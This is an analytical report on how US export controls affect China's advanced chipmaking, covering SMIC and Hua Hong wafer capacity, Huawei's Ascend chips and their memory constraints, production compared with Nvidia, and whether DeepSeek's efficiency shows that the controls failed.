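If the later rules on machines have had a large effect, it should show in how many advanced wafers China produces, but estimates of that number differ widely. In 2023 an industry source told CSIS that SMIC's two advanced plants could process 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of them at 7 nm. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026), citing Nikkei, put China's total 7 nm and 5 nm output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.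 SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. The estimates may differ partly because some count what installed machines could process and others count finished wafers.

If the lower figure is right, China's production of advanced wafers has grown little since 2023, and the export rules on chipmaking machines have probably hurt it a great deal. By SemiAnalysis' figures, SMIC has expanded quickly despite the rules, and a memory shortage does more to limit China's production of AI chips.

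Demand exceeds supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes factory space as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). But the utilization figure covers all of SMIC's processes, most of them old. When revenue reached a record $3.19 billion the next quarter, SMIC's co-chief executive credited products such as power-management and controller chips, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

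SMIC is also losing its monopoly on 7 nm production in China. Ahmad and Wagner write that it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong on the government's instructions. Hua Hong should be making several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. That is a small amount, but restrictions aimed at particular SMIC plants will matter less as more companies learn the process.

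### Who built China's tool industry?

Critics warned in 2022 that the restrictions would give Chinese suppliers the customers they lacked. Two publications from the same think tank differ on whether this happened for Chinese toolmakers.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls sped up China's shift to domestic chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the restrictions, despite years of subsidies. Once Chinese factories feared losing their foreign suppliers, they turned to domestic ones. Chinese toolmakers' share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and to 40% for etching and thin-film machines.

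Allen's study for CSIS attributes China's push to make its own chipmaking machines to Chinese policy rather than US restrictions. A 2006 plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for individual types of machine. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 rules had caused the boom, growth should have been faster after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted.

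The market-share figures are less reliable than they appear. Allen put Chinese toolmakers' share at 9.6% in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%, while an academic estimate for 2022 was 25%. A rise from 10% to 35% may therefore come partly from combining different methods. Stockpiling also distorts the shares. If Chinese toolmakers sell $5 billion of machines in a year when factories import $40 billion, their share is 11%. If imports then fall to $25 billion because factories have stockpiled enough machines, the share rises to 17% even though Chinese toolmakers' sales haven't changed.

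*China's Localization Drive* also says that toolmakers beat a 30% target from the 2015 plan. Allen lists this as a target for machines for 20–14 nm production, but most of the recent gains were probably in machines for older chips.

Allen's timing argument has a weakness. He points out that from 2019 the flash-storage maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American suppliers, before it faced any serious restrictions itself. But the United States had cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and YMTC was acting on the fear that it would be next, so American restrictions had already affected Chinese companies' plans before 2022. Allen accepts that the restrictions increased China's determination, but argues that the 2022 rules also took away the foreign parts and advice that Chinese toolmakers had relied on, so greater determination didn't have to mean faster progress.

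The evidence suggests that the Chinese state started and funded the industry, and that fear of restrictions brought it customers that decades of official pressure had not. China's policy would be hard to reverse now. Allen thinks nothing Washington could offer would persuade China to give it up, and the industry observers whom Ma quotes in a Chinese state newspaper say much the same.

Lithography remains the weakest part of China's chipmaking. The 2015 roadmap called for a Chinese immersion DUV machine, the kind used for 7 nm chips, before 2025. The toolmaker SMEE has built one, but nobody has confirmed that any factory uses it in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of a more advanced EUV machine, using former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. A prototype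 is still far from a machine that can run continuously in a factory, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which aims to close most of the gaps that SMIC had used. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China. It would also name five companies in law (SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, ChangXin Memory and Hua Hong) and cover all their plants and affiliates. Covering every plant would stop the companies from buying machines for an older plant and moving them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which the United States would apply its own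 rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defence act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the Trump administration had given technical advice on the bill but had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on that text, but it has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

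Maintenance probably matters most, because it affects machines China already has. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect all these machines to stop working within a year without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk itself was doubtful, because most of these engineers are Chinese and could change employers, and unauthorised suppliers already copy many parts. Parts such as the lasers inside DUV machines would be harder to replace, although a Beijing company, RSLaser, is trying.

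YMTC's history is a reason to be cautious about the one-year forecast. In 2022 an executive predicted that companies like it would last three months without their toolmakers. YMTC lost its American suppliers and shelved a new product, but recovered with government money, Chinese machines, its existing American ones, and Dutch and Japanese equipment. The MATCH Act is meant to cut off that Dutch and Japanese help. In the final negotiations, however, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get US permission, so the effect will depend on how often officials grant it.

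## Huawei's AI chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that one of the company's executives said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US limits on compute. But the main parts of Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, were foreign. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix.

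### Processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

American rules had kept TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, so Huawei ordered them through an intermediary. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo and estimates that it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) blames TSMC for failing to make basic checks.

TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in this way in 2023 and 2024. A 910C contains two dies and provides about 0.76 H100e of compute, so 3 million dies are enough for 1.5 million chips, or 1.1 million H100e before any assembly losses. RAND estimates the total at about 1 million H100s. That is more than six times the compute China bought legally as A800s and H800s before October 2023.

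Most of the memory came from Samsung. BIS announced its first restriction on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply, after months of press reports that a rule was coming. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to the makers of Western AI chips and had plenty to spare. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in that final month, and that its Chinese customers passed them on to Huawei. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip.

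As McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, the rule covers HBM sold on its own. Memory already attached to a processor falls under the rules for that chip. SemiAnalysis alleges that two Samsung distributors exploited this by shipping HBM on chips that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks the distributors stopped after it exposed them in 2025, but doubts that all HBM smuggling stopped.

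With these supplies, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and SemiAnalysis forecast that it would ship 805,000 in 2025. The breach at TSMC and the month's notice before the memory restrictions together gave Huawei about two years of production, which made its sales a misleading measure of the export restrictions' effect.

### Why memory ran out first

SMIC can now make enough processors to replace TSMC's, even at a low yield. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that only 26% of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked in September 2026. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the size used in Huawei's newest chips. At a 26% yield, 37 of them work, enough for 18 two-die chips. Making a million chips a year would then take about 4,500 wafers a month, which is roughly a quarter of the lowest estimate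 of China's advanced output and less than a tenth of SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's capacity.

Chinese HBM is much scarcer. ChangXin Memory (CXMT) could process about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in September 2025, but by the end of that year it was using only 5,000 a month for HBM. To make HBM, a factory has to etch vertical channels through each memory die, fill them with metal, thin the dies and bond them into a stack. One bad die can ruin the stack, so if each of eight dies survives 95% of the time, only 66% of the stacks work.

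SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It noted that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax the HBM rule, but had not asked for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. China's choice of request is good evidence of the memory shortage, since Chinese officials presumably know what their factories lack.

The restrictions do not fully prevent CXMT from expanding. The company stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024, and Japanese companies still sold it equipment for making the vertical channels. As of September 2025, BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List. Heffernan cites a Korean newspaper report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's H200.

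SemiAnalysis also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That is about 3.8 million H100e, over four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. The figure is an upper limit because it assumes that SMIC would use all its advanced capacity for Ascends. Memory is also scarce worldwide, and even Nvidia is considering using less of it in its next flagship chip, so without the rule Huawei would have had to outbid richer customers.

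### A chip designed around weaker memory

Huawei responded with a chip that probably uses no HBM. The Ascend 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 gigabytes of memory that Epoch AI thinks resembles LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops. CXMT already made LPDDR in large amounts. But the 950PR's memory is slower, supplying 1.6 terabytes of data per second, half as much as the 910C's.

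Huawei limited the damage by specialising its chips. An AI model first processes all the words of a question together, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one piece at a time, a stage called decode, and the chip must reread the model's numbers from memory for each piece. If it has to read 100 gigabytes each time, a chip with the 950PR's memory needs 62 milliseconds per piece, while one with 4 terabytes per second needs 25. In prefill the chip reads the same numbers once for many words, so slow memory delays it much less.

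The 950PR is meant for prefill. A sister chip, the 950DT, has the same processor with faster memory and is meant for decode and training. Huawei planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei can therefore save its HBM for the work that needs it.

The new processor, the 950, is also smaller. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the two in the 910C. At 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, the textbook formula gives a yield of 30% for the smaller die and 14% for the larger one. The change suits a company moving production from TSMC to SMIC, but it reduces performance. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.51 H100e, which makes it a third weaker than the 910C on paper. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make Ascends, and that TSMC may have made nearly all the earlier ones.

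### Under 4% of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column below converts those unit estimates to H100e, counting each 950 as 0.51 and each 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
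| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e, which differs slightly because of rounding. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip provides 6.6 times as much compute (3.9 H100 equivalents against 0.59). Nvidia therefore produces about 26 times as much compute in total. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would still produce only about 15% as much compute.

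The least certain part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. Without it, Huawei would have about 230,000 fewer chips and its share would fall to about 3%. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range, the share is 6%.

These figures probably overstate Huawei's performance, because its programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and wastes more of the hardware's speed. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C delivered 60% of an H100's performance, rather than the 76% its specifications imply.

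### Projections to 2028 and 2030

The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026. In Epoch AI's model, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of just under 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This baseline excludes slower memory like that in the 950PR. Huawei's published plans don't include such memory for later chips, but the company could use it again.

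Epoch AI then supposes that in 2028 Huawei also smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

| Gap between Nvidia and Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
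| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The 2026 gap in this table is much larger than the 26 times given above because the table leaves out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and the 950PR. As CXMT expands, Huawei is held back less by its lack of memory and more by its weak processors. There is a limit to how densely SMIC can pack circuits, so more memory alone would not let Huawei catch up. The 2028 figures also depend on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose specifications are still uncertain.

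In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100e a year. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times as large.

Huawei hopes to get past SMIC's limits by stacking processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is aiming for the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Starting with phone chips, as it is doing, makes sense because stacking makes the low yield of large dies even worse. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate that lets half of all two-die phone stacks work, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before stacking them would reduce this waste, and US rules don't cover most of the bonding machines that Huawei needs. But the first Ascend with stacked processors is due in 2030, about two years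 after Nvidia's first such chip.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output have differed severalfold. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a number SemiAnalysis rejected as far too low.

| Forecast for 2026 | Published | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | Sept 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Not given |
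| McGuire, median case | Dec 2025 | 1 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Dec 2025 | 2 million | about 4% |
| Epoch AI | Sept 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ on how many AI chips Huawei can make in 2026, but they nearly agree on how many Chinese HBM can support. Epoch AI thinks it will support 240,000, close to what SemiAnalysis forecast a year earlier. The rest of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects come from leftover foreign memory, smuggling and the 950PR, which uses slower memory. SemiAnalysis had said that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. That forecast now looks too low, mainly because Huawei uses slower memory for half its chips.

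McGuire did not model the supply of memory. His median case started from 400,000 chips in 2025, the high end of published estimates, and assumed growth from there. His aggressive case doubled every figure. He attributed an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but its September 2025 report gave that range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. The 800,000 chips in his aggressive case for 2025 are close to what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both consider the actual number. His conclusion still holds, because even in the aggressive case Huawei's compute is 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

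Some estimates also differ in whether they count dies, which are not usable chips until they have memory. Huawei's own projections for 2025 and 2026, which Bloomberg reported, include dies in its inventory, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that China's total compute will grow from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. These figures are much larger than Epoch AI's 880,000, which covers one company's production in one year, because they count everything China can use, including legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

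### What satellites show at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI how much power the servers at Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia could use. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Estimates based on the site's electrical substation and backup generators are 304 and 230 megawatts respectively, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

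Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated that three of the four buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts. To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Because the chips are not visible from space, the result relies on Epoch AI's sales estimates and can't independently confirm them.

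The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has about 7% as much compute. Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, so the size of the sites explains more of the difference than the efficiency of the chips.

At least one Chinese AI site is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly for ByteDance, has Ascend chips equivalent to 123,000 H100s, and projects 388,000 by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for Horinger in early 2028. Comparing single sites can mislead, since a country could spread its chips over many medium-sized ones. But Horinger already holds about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026,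 so China could not build many more sites like it from the same stock.

### The case for Huawei

Customers buy systems rather than single chips, and Huawei's systems are much more competitive than its chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's speed, but Huawei uses five times as many, so its system does almost twice as much arithmetic. SemiAnalysis judged the CloudMatrix arguably a generation ahead of the Nvidia and AMD systems on the market in 2025.

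Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. It should suit models that are divided into many specialised parts, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each word. Engineers can spread the experts over many weak chips, and the messages between the chips are small. However, distant chips in a SuperPoD share connections that may become congested, while the 72 chips in Nvidia's system can all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters.

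Linking more chips also uses more electricity, but China has plenty of cheap power, which makes inefficient chips worth running. It generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would gain from looser rules, has asked why China couldn't simply link four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes fewer AI chips than its rivals, and weaker ones. Even Heffernan, who thinks energy will decide the contest, estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity, so extra power cannot make up for the shortage of chips.

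The same limit applies to large systems, because each additional CloudMatrix takes 384 chips that other customers could have used. McGuire calculates that even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia systems.

Huawei's lower prices help it most in inference. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more in decode. A Chinese company that mainly runs finished models may therefore lose less by using Ascends than the H100e figures suggest.

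Demand for Huawei's AI chips is strong. Huawei expects revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the price of the 950PR has risen by about 20%, partly because of orders connected with DeepSeek's V4 model. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. DeepSeek is also planning a large order of Huawei chips for a new data centre of about one gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which cites Bloomberg.

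This shows that Ascends can serve a leading Chinese model to real users, which is more than some critics expected, but it is weaker evidence of how many chips Huawei can supply. Huawei's unit sales should nearly double in 2026, but 950PRs will make up half of the total. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's output in H100e will grow by only about 60%, the same rate as its expected revenue. Huawei could still beat its published schedule. According to ServerNews, it has moved the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027.

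### A large share of a small supply

According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that Huawei was on course for the largest share of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is consistent with an output of less than 4% of Nvidia's, because market share counts only chips sold in China. Suppose Chinese buyers get 300,000 H100e from Chinese suppliers and 700,000 from Nvidia in one year, then 500,000 and 100,000 the next. The Chinese suppliers' share rises from 30% to 83%, even though buyers get 40% less new compute.

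Both governments have pushed Nvidia out of China. The US restricted what the company could sell there, and Chinese regulators required new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market. Revenue shares can also mislead, because a shortage lets suppliers charge more for each chip.

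Before the restrictions, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be equivalent to 4.6 million to 5.8 million H100 chips, 5 to 6.5 times what Huawei will make that year.

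## DeepSeek's models and the argument over efficiency

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the AI industry, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. It appeared to have used very little compute, and many commentators concluded that the chip restrictions had failed.

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, co-founded the fund in 2015. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had that many.

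DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, which is V3 with extra training in reasoning, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's engineers gave the model maths and programming problems that a computer could mark, had it write 16 answers to each, and adjusted it to make successful approaches more likely. This training raised an early version's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek published the scores below, in per cent, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

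| Test | Subject | GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 | OpenAI o1 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School mathematics competition | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in maths and software repair, but was slightly behind in science and far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and charged 4% of OpenAI's price for o1, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025). By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day.

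### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the alarm came from the $5.576 million training cost given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That figure assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour for 2.788 million chip-hours. The main training took 2.664 million of them, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The total is equivalent to 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. R1's extra training added 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000.

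A simple calculation suggests that these figures are plausible, though some commentators called them Chinese propaganda. By a standard rule, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.664 million H800 hours, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its peak 8-bit speed, which is realistic. A similar calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.5 million hours.

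The figure is credible as the cost of the successful training run, but DeepSeek itself wrote that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out staff and data, and it uses a rental rate instead of the price of the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, for example, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, not including the servers to house them. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers, though they also used these for other models and for serving customers.

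Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a company uses to develop a leading model. On that assumption, developing V3 took at least 14 million H800 hours, worth $28 million.

Even so, V3's final training run used relatively little computing time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of similar or lower quality that took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many hours as V3. One design choice can explain nearly all of the difference. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 is divided into experts and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, so V3 does about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token. Google researchers had published large models of this kind years earlier.

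DeepSeek's engineers also made improvements of their own. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They had the chips exchange almost all their data while calculating, so the H800's slower links were almost no handicap.

### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argued that the restrictions might be speeding up Chinese AI. American companies can improve a model by buying more chips, so they have less reason to use each chip well than Chinese engineers, who can't buy more and have to find better methods. Brookings wrote that "scarcity fosters innovation" and argued that once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the methods.

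RAND and CSIS replied that DeepSeek had not yet faced much of a chip shortage. High-Flyer bought its A100s before any rule restricted them, and the H800s were legal. RAND argued that with properly drafted rules DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which is 6.7 times slower at arithmetic than the H100. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year instead of 57 days, and finishing in 57 days would have required 13,700 H20s.

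DeepSeek's parent company owned 10,000 A100s before the restrictions began. At the same share of peak 16-bit speed that DeepSeek got from its H800s, those chips could have trained V3 in about 35 days. V3 is therefore poor evidence that the restrictions failed, but a better rule in October 2022 would probably not have prevented it.

Another reply was that efficiency was improving everywhere. RAND estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. CSIS adds that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the restrictions, because trading firms compete on speed. Llama is a poor baseline for testing RAND's trend, because Meta had chosen a design that was simple and expensive to train. DeepSeek's saving over Llama is therefore weak evidence against the trend, even though it exceeds the 1.5-fold saving that the trend predicts for the five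 months between the two models.

RAND also pointed out that if a lack of compute produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This defeats the strongest version of Brookings' argument, but scarcity could still have changed what Chinese engineers worked on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently after the 2022 rules. The paper presents this as an association, and ChatGPT's release seven weeks after the rules also changed research priorities. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, nevertheless told Congress that efficiency is much more central to Chinese companies' research than to American companies', "largely out of necessity" (Chan, 2026).

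Liang did not think the restrictions had helped DeepSeek. In July 2024 he said that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and that money had never been a problem.

### Why efficiency and compute multiply

A company's useful training power is roughly its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 chips and an equally efficient American one has 100,000. If the Chinese company finds a way to get three times as much from each chip, it will have about as much training power as 30,000 of the American company's chips.

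| | Chinese company | American company | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Only the Chinese company uses it | 30,000 | 100,000 | 3.3 times |
| Both use it | 30,000 | 300,000 | 10 times |

The last row is closest to what happened, because DeepSeek published its methods in detail and American companies were soon adapting them. Leading American companies publish much less, so it is harder for DeepSeek to learn from their discoveries.

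Chip scarcity helped China overall only if it raised efficiency by a larger factor than it cut the supply of chips. If the restrictions cut a company's chips from 30,000 to 10,000, the company would benefit only if its methods became more than three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency triples every year, so the company's methods would have to be more than a year ahead of where they would have been without the restrictions. Nothing in DeepSeek's papers suggests that scarcity alone produced a gain that large.

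Efficiency also affects how long a company with less compute stays behind. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. With efficiency tripling each year, the two together give growth by a factor of 13.8. A company with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute, growing at the same rate, would reach the leader's current level in log(10) ÷ log(13.8) = 0.88 years, or ten and a half months. With a third of the compute, it would take five months. A Chinese model could therefore be only months behind despite a severe shortage of chips. If Chinese compute grows more slowly than American compute, the delay should lengthen.

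Chip scarcity also has effects that a single model's test scores do not show. RAND compares training to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures to find a good one, so a company with more compute can get through more failed attempts. Reasoning models also need more compute per use because they write long chains of working before they answer. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of chips is much more likely.

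Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, judged in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the restrictions had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models but might have limited how widely companies could offer them. He also cited press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting unused, many of them in badly run state-owned data centres. If so, some of the shortage that companies like DeepSeek faced arose because other organisations held chips they weren't using.

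### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes new ways of compressing the model's record of earlier text. With very long inputs, V4 needs 27% as much compute as its predecessor, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* V4 was also the first flagship model that DeepSeek optimised for Huawei chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said this would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

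There is good evidence that V4 does not depend on American hardware for inference, but not that it was trained without it, although much of the coverage treated V4 as a model built without American hardware. According to Cunningham, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei did not say for which stage. The stage matters because most of the computation happens in pre-training, when the model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training, which refines the result, needs much less computation and largely resembles inference. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, write that several sources suggest a mix of H800s and Ascend 910Cs, but that the matter is contested. Cunningham finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips and thinks the company still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

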